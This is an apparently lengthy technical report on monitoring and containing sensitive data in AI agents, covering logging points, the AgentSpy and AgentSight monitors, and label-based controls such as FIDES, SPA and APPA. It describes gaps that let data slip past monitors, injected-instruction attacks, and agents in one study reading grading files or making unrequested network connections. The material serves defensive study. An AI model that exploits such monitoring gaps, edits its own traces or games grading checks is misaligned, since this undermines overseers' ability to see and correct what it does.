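A correct label protects data only if the software that handles the data acts on the label. Companies that use Microsoft 365 can set a rule that stops Copilot from processing emails and documents labelled Confidential. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a small test in which the rule worked. The author sent a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it could find an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

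In early 2026 the rule failed for two mail folders. In a service notice of 3 February quoted by Office365ITPros, Microsoft attributed the failure to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in Sent Items and Drafts. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, Microsoft said in the same notice that Copilot Chat was "incorrectly" processing emails with a confidential label. Customers had reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February.

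The emails were labelled correctly and the affected companies had the right rule, so a posture scan on 1 February could have listed both without showing a problem. Office365ITPros also asked whether the error had always been there or came with a later change. Without an answer, a company can't tell from the report dates alone how long Copilot had been reading its labelled mail.

The consequences were probably milder than some headlines suggested. As John points out, the folders were the users' own, so the fault did not by itself give anyone access to a colleague's mailbox. But a company that sets such a rule wants to keep certain text away from the assistant altogether. Once Copilot has summarised a confidential draft, the user can paste the summary into a new, unlabelled document and share it with people who never had access to the draft.

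### Checking data on its way out

Data loss prevention (DLP) applies the same categories to transfers. IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?* describes products that monitor email, messaging, cloud storage, and devices such as laptops and phones. These products alert staff to unauthorised transfers, and some also block them. In Purview, DLP rules can use the same patterns that help to assign labels. A rule might block any email containing a card number from going to an outside address. Unlike a posture scan, DLP examines events, so it can record when a particular message was about to leave.

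Pattern matching works well for verbatim copies. The payment email from the Pokee agent contained a complete card number, which a checksum and a nearby word such as "card" would easily identify. A rule would have stopped the email only if it triggered on a single card number, but to limit false alarms, Microsoft advises companies to pair high-confidence patterns with low counts, "say five to 10", and low-confidence patterns with counts of 20 or more.

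In the refund example, DLP would inspect the courier email at the right moment but find no match for "in financial difficulty". If it can read the traffic to the model provider, though, it will either raise seven alerts for one ordinary task, one for each copy of the customer's record, or block the agent from working. The shop will probably exempt the provider, and the exemption will also cover any record that the agent had no reason to read.

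Andrew Bales, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that DLP developed around a sequence in which a person opened information, downloaded it and sent it to an outsider. An agent connected directly to a data source doesn't have to follow that sequence. Bales recommends controls closer to the data, such as limiting which environments people and AI systems can enter, but he still sees a use for DLP as long as people share things they shouldn't.

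Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (2026), based on an October survey of 433 IT and security professionals, provides the best-known recent figure on how well DLP works. Among respondents who had experienced data loss, only 16% reported that DLP had blocked their most significant incident before the data left. IT Brew describes this as 16% of reported detections, which is a different quantity. An email that DLP stops at the outbox rarely becomes a company's most significant incident, so the question mostly captures failures. A company whose DLP stopped 99 out of 100 transfers could still answer "no" because of the hundredth.

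The survey also had an interested sponsor, Jazz, which sells an alternative to rule-based DLP and calls the rule-based kind broken in an advertisement on the survey's web page. That is a reason for caution about the 16%, though it doesn't make the answers false. Another result is more useful for tracking because it concerns a specific task. Respondents chose generative AI most often as a route by which data might leave, yet only 29% could routinely report what sensitive data had been sent to such tools over the previous 30 days.

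## Where an agent's actions can be recorded

A posture scan can find the bankruptcy in the online shop's ticket system but can't show how it got there. To trace that, the shop needs a record of what the agent read, what it did next and where the result went. The shop can record these events at five points, but no single point captures the whole refund.

### Five recording points

The agent's software can write its own trace. A gateway, a program between the agent and its tools, can log each call it passes on. The operating system can log system calls, the requests that programs make to it when they open a file, start another program or connect to a network address. A network monitor can log network connections. The service that receives a request, such as the ticket system or the mail server, usually keeps an audit log.

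| Recording point | What one event contains | What it misses | Does it need the agent's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own trace | A model call or tool call, with its text if the software keeps it | Whatever happens inside a program that the agent starts | Yes, because the agent's software writes it |
| Gateway | The tool, its arguments and its result | The model's reasoning, and calls that take another route | Yes, unless the company blocks the other routes |
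| Operating system | The program, the system call, the file or address, and the time | The purpose, and usually the content | No |
| Network | The addresses, the time and the amount of data | Encrypted content, and anything that stays on the machine | No |
| Audit log of the receiving service | The account, the action, the object and the time | Where the data came from | No, but the service's operator has to keep the log and share it |

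The trace is the most detailed record of what the model received and requested, but it shows little of what other programs do when the agent runs them. Bühler and colleagues describe an agent that had to find fabricated references in a bibliography. The agent ran a short piece of code, which the trace records as one action. According to the operating system's log, this code connected 35 times to Crossref, a database of academic publications, to look up seven titles. These connections were harmless, but a script that uploaded the user's private keys would also appear in the trace as one action.

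In most agents the surrounding software writes the trace, so a tool call is recorded even if the model leaves it out of its reply. However, an agent running on someone's computer usually has that person's access rights. If it can run commands and the trace is a file in the user's own folder, it can probably edit or delete the trace.

Audit logs have a different weakness. They identify the account that acted, so if the agent works through an employee's account, the ticket system will log the employee as the ticket's author. The shop can avoid this by giving the agent its own account.

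### The refund at each recording point

Suppose the shop runs the agent on its own server and keeps the full text of every call in the trace and at the gateway. All tool calls go through the gateway except those to the memory, which is a local file. The shop also has its own mail server, and all connections are encrypted.

| Step | Trace | Gateway | Operating system | Receiving service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
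| A1, reads the customer's record | The record | The record | Connection to the database | The agent's account read this record |
| A2, reads the carrier's page | The page | The page | Connection to the carrier | A visit, in the carrier's own log |
| A3, queries the carrier | The tracking number | The tracking number | Connection to the carrier | A query, in the carrier's own log |
| A4, writes the ticket | The ticket's text | The ticket's text | Connection to the ticket system | A new ticket by the agent's account |
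| A5, emails the courier firm | The email | The email | Connection to the mail server | Sender, recipient and time |
| A6, saves a note | The note | Nothing | The agent opened the memory file for writing | No separate service |
| A7, retrieves and posts the note | The note and the post, in a second trace | The post | The agent opened the memory file, then connected to the chat service | A new message in the staff channel |

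A network monitor would log the same connections as the operating system and how much data each one carried, but it would not record anything about the memory file.

Only the trace and the gateway log contain the words "in financial difficulty". In the operating system's log, A5 looks like any other email, because the agent connects to the shop's own mail server, which then contacts the courier. The courier's address is in the mail server's log, so an investigator who has only the system records has to match that log with the operating system's by time.

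These records can also be misleading. Suppose the shop sets an alert for when the agent reads a customer's record and then connects to another company. The alert would flag A3, in which the agent sent only a tracking number, and miss A5, in which it disclosed the customer's finances.

### One event, written out

A useful record of A5 needs eight fields. Two existing standards can represent most of them. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data. It records each operation as a span with a start, an end, an identifier and usually a reference to a parent span. PROV, the W3C's provenance model, records entities, activities and agents.

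| Field | Value for A5 | In OpenTelemetry | In PROV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 15 September 2026, 14:03:27 UTC | Start and end of the span | Start and end of the activity |
| Session | refund-8812 | Conversation identifier, on the model call | A larger activity, such as the whole workflow |
| Person acted for | Customer 4417, through the account "support-agent" | No field in the tool span | An agent for whom the software agent acts |
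| Tool | send_email | Tool name | An activity |
| Object read | None in this step | No field in the tool span | An entity that the activity used |
| Destination | The courier firm's dispatch desk | Only inside the arguments, which are optional | No core relation, but the company can add an attribute |
| Content or its hash | The email's text, or a hash of it | Arguments, which are optional | An entity that an activity generated |
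| Parent event | Model call 6 | Parent span | The activity that informed this one |

The parent event matters because A5 itself reads no data. The investigator has to trace the email back to the model call that requested it, then to that call's prompt, and then to the tool call in A1 that brought in the customer's record.

A hash lets the shop confirm later that a copy is identical to the original email without keeping the email in the log. Changing one letter changes the hash, so hashes can't connect "in financial difficulty" with a note about a bankruptcy. Making that connection requires the text itself and a way to compare meanings.

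By default, software that follows OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* keeps neither the text nor a hash. The conventions treat instructions, user messages and model outputs as sensitive and often large, and recommend leaving them out unless the user turns recording on. Tool arguments and results are also optional. With the defaults, the record of A5 would show when the agent ran an email tool and whether the call failed, but not the recipient or the message. The model call has a recommended field for a server address, but that is the model provider's address, not the courier's.

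The conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that on 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release. Two products advertised as supporting them may therefore record different fields, so a company has to check what its own software records.

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines the PROV model in full. An entity is a piece of data, an activity is a process, and an agent is a person or program responsible for an activity, so the term covers more than AI agents. In the refund, model call 6 used the prompt, which included the customer's record, and generated the text of the email. The use and generation relations don't establish that the email came from the record, because the call also used the rest of the prompt. PROV has a separate relation for derivation, and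 a person or program has to decide whether it applies.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adapts PROV to AI agents by treating each tool call and model call as an activity, and each prompt and response as an entity. A programmer adds one line to each tool's code and puts a wrapper around the model, and the software then records inputs and outputs automatically. Tools without that line aren't recorded this way.

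They demonstrate the system on a metal 3D-printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in which an AI agent chooses the settings for each layer. A print can have thousands of layers, and each decision becomes an input to the next, so a mistake in one layer can affect all the later ones. An engineer can query the provenance graph to trace a bad layer back to the prompt and data behind it. The preliminary evaluation shows that such queries are possible but doesn't measure how often they find the right cause.

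A path in this graph means that one thing could have affected another. In the refund example, the graph would connect the bankruptcy note to the carrier query in A3, because the note was in the prompt when the model wrote the query. It would connect the note to A5 for the same reason. The graph narrows the search to everything after A1, which here is nearly the whole run.

Real provenance records also vary in what they leave out. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) includes a record of a chemistry calculation that lists the inputs, the outputs, the start and end times and the computer, but has no field for a person or a recipient. Tracing a disclosure requires both of those fields, which a chemist can usually do without.

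### AgentSpy: recording from outside the agent

AgentSpy, built by Bühler and colleagues, starts the agent in a small virtual machine and logs the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every program the agent starts. It doesn't depend on the agent's trace. From these logs it counts how often the agent ran each command, opened each file and contacted each host. To keep the log manageable, it leaves out most calls on files that are already open, so the log can show that the agent opened a customer file but not how much of the file it read.

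Bühler and colleagues' figure of 18% for unrelated activity comes from 88 combinations of task and model. These covered three models from July and August 2026, and in each combination Codex passed the task's own tests in all three runs. Two of the researchers inspected the logs independently and flagged 16 combinations. They disagreed on only two of the 88.

The rate varied widely by model: 11 of 27 combinations for DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash, 3 of 21 for Z.ai's glm-5.3-flash and 2 of 40 for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra. One unrelated activity in a single run was enough to flag a combination. Of the 16 flagged combinations, eight involved network access that the task didn't call for, six involved reading the files used to grade the task, and five involved exploring the machine, with some involving more than one of these. The definition is also strict. One flagged agent searched DuckDuckGo for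 a suspicious reference after Crossref gave no clear answer, which many people would consider part of checking a bibliography. The 18% is good evidence that passing a test reveals little about what else an agent did, but it isn't a rate of misconduct, let alone of leaks.

AgentSpy also compares runs with each other. It converts the counts for commands, files and hosts into proportions and calculates, for each of the three types,

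similarity = Σ min(*p*ₐ, *p*ᵦ) / Σ max(*p*ₐ, *p*ᵦ),

where *p*ₐ and *p*ᵦ are the proportions for one resource in runs *a* and *b*. It then averages the three results. Sets of runs of the same task scored higher than mixed sets in 92.2% of comparisons. This was a fairly easy test, because Bühler and colleagues mixed in runs of the task whose instructions differed most.

Comparing proportions can also hide a single upload. If one run contacts only the carrier, and another contacts the carrier 35 times and a public file host once, their similarity for hosts is 35/37, or about 0.95. A developer who looked only for low scores would miss the upload. The file host would still be visible to anyone who read the list of hosts.

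For security, AgentSpy instead applies fixed rules to individual system calls. The rules cover reading passwords and keys, changing files outside the agent's working folder, gaining extra privileges or running untrusted programs, and contacting hosts that aren't on an approved list. Bühler and colleagues tested one case from each of five attack categories, running each case five times with the attack and five times without it, for a total of 50 runs. They used an older model, gpt-5.1-codex-max, because it was known to follow such attacks often.

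The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 attacked runs, and AgentSpy detected 14 of those 18. All four misses belonged to one category, in which the attack changed a setting inside the permitted folder and would have done harm only later. AgentSpy raised no false alarms in the 32 runs without harmful behaviour, but with so few runs, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%, at 95% confidence. The five test scenarios are also less varied than ordinary office work.

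An approved list would probably have caught the uploads to the public paste service and file host that OpenAI reported. It wouldn't catch A5, because the shop has to approve its own mail server for the agent to work.

Bühler and colleagues found no significant slowdown from monitoring in 12 comparisons, each with ten monitored runs and ten unmonitored ones. They acknowledge that a test of that size can detect only large effects. In one comparison, the median run took 141 seconds with monitoring and 107 without, and even that difference was not significant. Identical runs varied so much in duration that any slowdown may not matter in practice, but the test doesn't rule one out.

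### AgentSight: joining messages to system events

A log of system calls doesn't contain the model's reasons for an action. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds them by recording the messages between the agent and the model provider. Those messages are encrypted on the network, so AgentSight reads them on the agent's machine, at the point where the software encrypts or decrypts them. It does this with eBPF, a Linux feature for running small monitoring programs in the core of the operating system, which it also uses to record the programs, files and connections the agent then uses.

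It then links a model's response to later events using three kinds of evidence. The first is which program started which. If the agent started a shell and the shell started an upload program, the upload belongs to the agent. The second is whether an event occurs within a short window after the response, between 100 and 500 milliseconds. The third is whether the same text, such as a file name or web address, appears in both the response and the event. A second language model then checks whether the linked events fit the agent's task.

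Zheng and colleagues claim that this evidence definitively establishes cause, but elsewhere they more accurately describe the linking as heuristic. A command that an agent schedules for midnight runs long after the window closes, and the scheduler starts it rather than the agent. If two responses arrive within the same half second, an action's timing can match both. AgentSight reconstructed an entire test attack, merging 521 events into 37, and the second model recognised it, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the links are correct in general.

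The measured slowdown from AgentSight was 0.4% for compiling software, 3.4% for examining a code repository and 4.9% for writing code, an average of 2.9%. Each figure comes from three runs with AgentSight and three without. In Bühler and colleagues' tests, the standard deviation between identical runs was at least 7% of the median, so three runs are too few to measure an effect of about 3%. The slowdown is probably small, but these figures are not precise to a tenth of a percent.

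### A read, then a connection

Suppose the operating system's log shows that an agent opened a file of customer records and connected to an outside host two seconds later. The agent may have uploaded the file, sent one line of it, or made an unrelated request, such as one for the weather. The amount of data sent can rule out some of these. If the file is 40 megabytes and the agent sent two kilobytes, it didn't send the whole file, but it could still have disclosed one customer's bankruptcy.

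The time between the two events doesn't help much either, because the record stays in the context long after the agent last opened the file. To find out what data left, the investigator needs the content of the outgoing message, which can come from the trace, the gateway or a monitor that reads the text before encryption. AgentSight as described reads the traffic with the model provider, which shows the model's instructions for what a tool should send, but not what a script added on its own.

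Tools that run on someone else's servers leave another gap in the record. If the shop's agent sends a document to an online translation tool, the shop's system log records the connection, and the agent's trace records the document and the translation. The translation company may keep the document or pass it to another model provider. No monitor on the shop's machine can record that, and the shop may not have access to the translation company's logs.

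### Commercial monitors

Companies can also buy monitoring software for agents. Zheng and colleagues list Langfuse, LangSmith and Datadog as industry tools that trace events inside the agent's application, such as its reasoning and choice of tools. If the company has turned on content recording, these traces can help reconstruct what the model received and requested. Zheng and colleagues argue that such tools can't follow an agent's work once the agent runs a separate program. Bühler and colleagues found the same gap in agents' own traces.

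Neither group tested these products, so the criticism is based only on how the products work. The closest thing to an outside test is Bühler and colleagues' test of Falco, a free system monitor that AgentSpy uses for its security rules. They replaced Falco's standard rules with their own, so their results don't show how well it works as supplied.

A buyer can test a monitor before relying on it by giving an agent an invented customer record and having it quote the record in a ticket, reword it in an email and upload it through a script. The monitor passes if its log contains all three events, with the destination and enough content to recognise the record.

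### The log as a sensitive copy

If the shop turned on every optional field in OpenTelemetry's conventions, the log of the refund's first session would contain the 13 passages the model provider received about the bankruptcy, three more in the model's outputs, and four in the tools' arguments and results. Engineers who maintain the monitoring system could then read about the customer's finances without ever having access to the customer database.

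For live systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry suggests keeping the content in a separate store with its own access rules and putting only a reference to it in the span. Engineers can then see that the email tool failed, but only an investigator can open the email. The shop still has to protect the store and decide when to delete from it.

An investigator also needs to know that nobody has changed the log. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. If someone alters the record of A5, its hash no longer matches the one in the next entry. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the shop should regularly send the latest hash to a system that neither the agent nor its administrators can change. This protects entries only after the software has written them, so it can't reveal an event that the software never recorded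 or correct an entry that was wrong from the start.

Few published systems seem to offer this protection. Wang and colleagues surveyed 71 works on tracing agents and found little reporting of traces that were tamper-evident or attested (accompanied by proof of which software produced them). The survey may have missed some systems because it found works by following citations from 15 starting works, and some systems may have protection that their descriptions don't mention.

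Tamper evidence can conflict with privacy, because the shop may later have to delete the customer's data. Removing the email from a chained log breaks the chain. If the text is kept in a separate store and the log contains only its hash, the shop can delete the text and leave the chain intact. But with an ordinary hash, anyone who guesses a short, predictable sentence such as "the customer is bankrupt" can confirm it by hashing the guess and comparing the result with the log. A hash that also depends on a secret key prevents this, as long as the key is stored outside the log.

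## Following sensitivity labels through an agent

The shop's trace and gateway log let an investigator reconstruct the refund after the courier has received the email. With labels, the shop can step in before the email is sent. The agent's software attaches a label such as "confidential" to the customer's record, copies the label to whatever the agent makes from the record, and checks it before each tool call. Computer scientists call this information-flow control.

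### The join rule

In 1976, Dorothy Denning proposed arranging labels in a lattice, where some labels are more restrictive than others and any two have a join, written ⊔. The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. For example, the join of "public" and "confidential" is "confidential".

If a program computes *z* from *x* and *y*, then *z* gets the label ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*). Data may flow to a destination only if the data's label is no more restrictive than the destination's, written ℓ(data) ⊑ ℓ(destination).

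*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that a label can also be a list of permitted readers. Joining two such labels keeps only the readers who appear on both lists. Suppose the refund team and customer 4417 may read one record, and the refund team and customer 5120 may read another. Only the refund team may read a summary of both records.

Taint tracking applies the join rule while a program runs. Take a program that loads the customer's record and then runs this line:

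`query = "status?parcel=" + tracking_number`

The program builds the query from a fixed piece of text and the tracking number, so the query gets the tracking number's label, even though the bankruptcy note is also in the computer's memory.

A language model has no such line. It computes each word from the whole context, and nobody can reliably tell from outside which parts mattered. It is safest to assume that the output depends on everything, so the output gets the join of all the labels in the context. Restrictive labels then spread to outputs that contain none of the sensitive data, until nearly everything has the same label and the label is no longer informative. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion", and the older term is "label creep".

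### FIDES, line by line

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a system called FIDES around the planner, the part of the agent's software that handles each new message by querying the model, running a tool or replying to the user. They start with a basic planner that keeps the conversation history and one label for all of it. After two lines that declare its inputs, this planner works as follows.

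| Line | What the planner does | When the customer's record arrives (A1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Retrieves the saved history and its label | The customer's message, public |
| 4 | Adds the new message to the history | Adds the record |
| 5 | Joins the history's label with the message's label | Public ⊔ confidential = confidential |
| 6 | Checks what kind of message it is | A tool result |
| 7 | After a user message or tool result, queries the model with the labelled history | Sends the history as confidential |
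| 8 | After a request for a tool call, puts the request's label on the tool and on every argument | The model's next request is confidential, including any tracking number in it |
| 9 | After a final reply, passes the reply on with its label | The reply is confidential |

The loop around the planner enforces the policy. It gives the model's response the label of everything that went into the query. Before it runs a tool, it checks the call against the policy. Afterwards, it labels the result with the join of the call's label, the arguments' labels and the labels of any stored data the tool read. It gives the same label to any data the tool wrote.

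For confidentiality, the policy allows a call only if everyone who can read the destination may read the data. Ordinary code makes this check, and the language model only proposes calls in Costa and colleagues' algorithms. This contradicts Shim and colleagues' statement that the model performs all policy enforcement in FIDES.

### The refund with one label

Suppose only the refund team and the customer may read the customer's record. After the basic planner has read it, the outgoing calls are handled as follows.

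| Step | Who would receive the arguments | Policy check |
|---|---|---|
| A2, requests the carrier's page | The carrier | Fails |
| A3, queries the carrier with the tracking number | The carrier | Fails |
| A4, writes the ticket | Everyone who can open the ticket | Passes if that is only the refund team |
| A5, emails the courier firm | The courier firm | Fails |

A2 fails because requesting a page sends a web address, and the model wrote that address after reading the record. A3 contains only a number that the customer supplied, but it fails for the same reason as A5, and the labels don't distinguish the two calls. An employee who reviews the failed calls will find two false alarms and one real disclosure. If the agent had contacted the carrier before it opened the record, A2 and A3 would have passed.

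### Results that the model does not read

The full version of FIDES avoids much of this by keeping restricted results out of the context. If a tool result's label is more restrictive than the history's label, the planner stores the result and its label in a variable and adds only the variable's name to the history, so the history's label stays the same. The planner can do this separately for each field of a result, so the model might see the order number but only a name such as "#record_0.note" for the bankruptcy note. When the model uses that name in a tool call, the planner substitutes the stored text and its label.

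With the note in a variable, the refund context is still public after A1, and A2 and A3 pass. The model can put the variable into the ticket without reading the note. If it puts the variable into the email to the courier, the argument has the note's label and the call fails. If the model writes the email itself, it can't mention the financial difficulty, because it hasn't read the note.

But the ticket in A4 contains a summary, and some model has to read the note to write it. FIDES can pass the variable to a second model that has no tools and store the answer in a new variable with the joined label. The main model can also open a variable and read it, but this raises the label of the history from then on.

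A middle course is to let the second model answer only yes or no, or pick from a fixed list. FIDES includes the type of answer in the label, so a policy can accept a yes or no where it would reject free text. Costa and colleagues reason that such a short answer is of little use to an attacker who wants to smuggle in instructions or extract data. But a single yes or no can reveal the whole secret, as when the question is "Is this customer bankrupt?". An agent can also ask repeatedly, and 54 yes-or-no answers are enough to convey any 16-digit number.

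### What the FIDES evaluation measured

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings (office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack). They ran each configuration five times. Averaging their results over the four settings gives these completion rates, without attacks:

| Planner | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 84% | 84% |
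| Basic, with policy checks | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 50% | 61% |

Adding label checks to the basic planner halved its completion rate, and using variables recovered part of the loss. The stronger model, o1, recovered more because it handled variables better. In the travel tasks, the basic planner with checks did better than FIDES for both models, because the policies there rarely blocked anything and variables only made the tasks harder.

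AgentDojo also plants instructions in the text that agents read. The basic planner without checks carried out 152 of these attacks by Costa and colleagues' own count, which excludes cases the benchmark misjudged. The planners with checks carried out none.

These figures are better evidence about untrusted text than about sensitive data. FIDES labels data for both trustworthiness and confidentiality, but in the tests it created variables only for untrusted results. The tests therefore didn't measure what happens when an agent has to work without reading a confidential note.

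The tests' policy for sending email is also too loose for the shop. It allows a message to someone who isn't a permitted reader as long as the context contains only trusted text, on the theory that the user must have wanted it. If the shop trusts its own records and the planner keeps the carrier's page in a variable, the context at A5 is trusted, and the policy would allow the email. The tests applied the stricter policy, which always requires recipients to be permitted readers, to only one tool, the one that adds people to calendar events.

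FIDES formally guarantees explicit secrecy, which covers the data that an agent puts into a call but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of calls. Suppose the agent opens the bankruptcy note and then sends the carrier a standard fee-waiver request, taking the wording and the address from variables that hold the carrier's public page. The confidentiality check passes because the arguments are public, even though the agent sent the request because of the note.

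Costa and colleagues argue that a guarantee covering such choices would forbid nearly every outgoing call once an agent has read confidential data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a mathematical model of agents, counters that ignoring choices protects least where data and control are interchangeable, because a program can then leak data efficiently through its choices.

### Planning before the agent reads anything

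In *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), the model writes a complete plan before any tool runs and never receives a tool's result. The plan consists of six kinds of step: retrieving a stored result, calling a tool, having a second model process text, showing something to the user, branching and looping. Each step names its inputs, so software can apply the join rule to the plan much as it would to an ordinary program.

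A plan for the refund takes the tracking number from the customer's message, so A3 gets the message's label and passes, even though the agent reads the record first. If the plan instead builds the courier email from the record, the email gets the record's label, and the software rejects the plan before running any step.

SPA also labels the decisions in a plan. Suppose a plan contains the instruction "if the note mentions insolvency, ask the courier to waive the fee". The software keeps a control label, *pc*, and on entering a branch it calculates

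*pc*′ = *pc* ⊔ ℓ(condition).

It then joins *pc*′ to the label of every step in the branch. The condition reads the confidential note, so the fee request counts as confidential and fails. This covers implicit influence, which explicit secrecy leaves out, as long as the influence runs through a branch or loop in the plan.

SPA makes the agent less flexible. The agent can't read the carrier's page and then decide what to do, so the plan has to cover each possibility in advance. One forbidden tool call ends the whole request. SPA also doesn't label the fields of a result separately, so it treats the delivery address in the customer's record as just as confidential as the bankruptcy note. A legitimate email telling the courier where to collect the parcel would fail unless the customer's message supplied the address.

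On AgentDojo with OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano, turning on the label checks reduced task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%. About 53% of trials ended because the checks rejected the plan. Girrens and Wang attribute this mainly to trust labels, since many ordinary tasks use outside text in an action that requires trusted input. Checking only confidentiality might reduce task completion less, but they don't report results for that.

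The labels added little protection as measured by AgentDojo. Planning first had already cut the success rate of attacks to 0.4%, and the labels reduced it to zero. But AgentDojo doesn't measure whether an agent overshares on its own initiative, as in A5, and that is where confidentiality labels would matter most to the shop.

### Keeping only the labels that mattered

Another approach is to find out which parts of the context the output needed. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, introduced a method that works in four steps:

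1. The model produces an output *y* from the full context.
2. The software removes every document whose label is more restrictive than some lower label, such as "public".
3. It calculates how well the model would have predicted *y* from what remains.
4. If the prediction is nearly as good, it runs the model again on the reduced context, and uses the new output with the lower label.

For the third step, they define the utility of a context as

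*U* = −(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gives to the *i*th token (a word or part of a word) of *y*. This is the negative of perplexity, a standard measure of how much a text surprises a model. The method accepts the reduced context if *U* falls by no more than a chosen tolerance, λ.

As an invented example, suppose the tokens of the A3 query have an average probability (geometric mean) of 0.80 with the customer's record and 0.79 without it. Perplexity rises only from 1.25 to 1.27, because the tracking number is also in the customer's message. For the courier email, the average might fall from 0.5 to 0.05 without the record, raising perplexity from 2 to 20. With λ at 0.1, the query gets the public label and the email stays confidential.

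The second run makes the lower label safe because the new query comes from a context without the record, so it can't contain the bankruptcy. A crude test in the third step makes the answer worse, but the label is still correct. Removing all the confidential documents together also catches information that appears in more than one of them. If the note were in two confidential files and the software removed only one at a time, the other copy would still support the email, and neither file would seem to matter.

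Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on invented personal details, news articles and agent conversations. It found exactly the right label in at least 75% of cases on each dataset, and improved on the plain join in at least half. In over 85% of cases in the agent conversations, it gave a more permissive label than the comparison method, which has the model predict the label itself.

The method needs extra computation on each call and access to the model's probabilities. When there are many different lists of readers, the software may have to try many reduced contexts. Siddiqui and colleagues prove that their search finds every minimal label if extra documents never make the model worse, but they acknowledge that extra documents sometimes do. The method also doesn't lower the label when a task needs the secret, so the ticket summary in A4 correctly stays confidential.

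A label could instead record how much information reached an output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes borrowing from quantitative information flow, which measures how much an output reduces an observer's uncertainty about a secret. *GIF* (2026) attempts this by calculating how much small changes in each part of the input affect the model's output. It can certify that a passage had no effect, in which case the passage's label doesn't need to spread.

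However, the average amount of information an answer conveys can be misleading. If one customer in 1,000 is bankrupt, the answer to "Is this customer bankrupt?" conveys about 0.011 bits on average, because it is almost always no. A policy that ignored anything below a tenth of a bit would allow the question, even though the answer would fully disclose the bankrupt customer's status.

### Letting data out on purpose

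Sometimes the agent should send labelled data, such as the tracking number that the carrier needs. Declassification, the deliberate and authorised lowering of a label, makes this possible, but it is hard to make one exception without allowing others.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev et al., 2026) handles this by approving individual calls instead of changing the context's label. When the check blocks a call, an authority can approve or reject that exact call, with its final arguments. The authority may be a fixed rule, a person or another model, and the company sets limits in advance on what each one can approve. Each decision applies once. If a shop employee approves A3, the context remains confidential, and A5 needs its own approval, as does another query with a different tracking number.

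APPA offers other ways around a block. Approved software can produce a redacted version of the data with a lower label. The agent can also read the record in a temporary branch that returns only a value from a fixed set, while the main context keeps its old label. Reading more data never removes a block, because in APPA each read leaves the label unchanged or makes it more restrictive.

One tool in Kravchenko and colleagues' tests reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider in a single call. The context is still labelled public when the agent requests the call, so a check of the current label would allow it, and the confidential data would be detected only after the email was sent. Before the check, APPA adds the label of the data that the tool is about to read.

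In their tests, agents with APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 guarded runs. These results don't show how well an authority would judge an ordinary mistake such as A5. A person who approves fifty tracking queries a day may approve the courier email without reading it. Using a model instead avoids fatigue, but its explanations can disclose the information it is protecting, so the checking model in Shim and colleagues' system answers only "safe" or "blocked".

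*Agent libOS* (2026) ties each release to a particular agent, destination and content, and to particular versions of the source data. It does not claim to control the recipient after delivery. Such a release is better for tracking than the other remedies because it can leave a record of which text the shop allowed each recipient to receive.

### How labels spread among several agents

Dividing work among agents could limit label creep, since an agent that never receives the customer's record never acquires its label. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how much this helps. They assumed that an agent keeps every label it receives and passes it on with its data, and that nobody can declassify anything. Their measure of lost usefulness is

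loss = (tool calls that introduce a high label or run under one) / (all tool calls).

The first session of the refund has six steps. If a single agent reads the record first, the loss is 6/6, or 100%. If it contacts the carrier first, the loss is 4/6, or 67%. Using a second agent to handle only the carrier would also reduce the loss to 67%.

Some of this loss comes from the task and some from how the agents are connected. To separate the two, Gregory and colleagues subtract the loss in an ideal network, where two agents are directly linked if and only if the task requires them to exchange data. They call the remainder excess loss.

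They generated 1,000 random task graphs, each with 20 tool calls distributed among five agents, and compared nine network layouts. Denser networks had lower loss, with a correlation of −0.96 between loss and density (the share of possible direct links that exist). In a sparse network, data passes through intermediaries, and each one acquires the data's sensitivity label. With four sensitive calls, the excess loss was about 5 percentage points for a star, where every message goes through a central agent, 4 for a hierarchy, 3 for a ring and zero for a fully connected network.

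The correlation compares ranks across nine layouts, so it shows that denser networks almost always did better but not by how much. The star's 5 points are modest. The four sensitive calls themselves count towards the loss, so no layout can get below 20%. Dense networks also have more links to monitor. A fully connected group of five agents has 10 links, and one of twenty has 190. Giving the sensitive tools to particular agents reduced the loss in every layout. For the shop, this would mean giving the customer database to one agent and the carrier to another.

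The simulation didn't use a language model. The simulated agents pass on only what a later call needs, whereas the agents that El Yagoubi and colleagues tested sent each other far more. The loss also includes calls that a policy would allow, such as a ticket that only the refund team can open. The results are useful for comparing layouts but not for predicting how many tasks a company's agents would fail to finish.

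### An upper limit on where the data went

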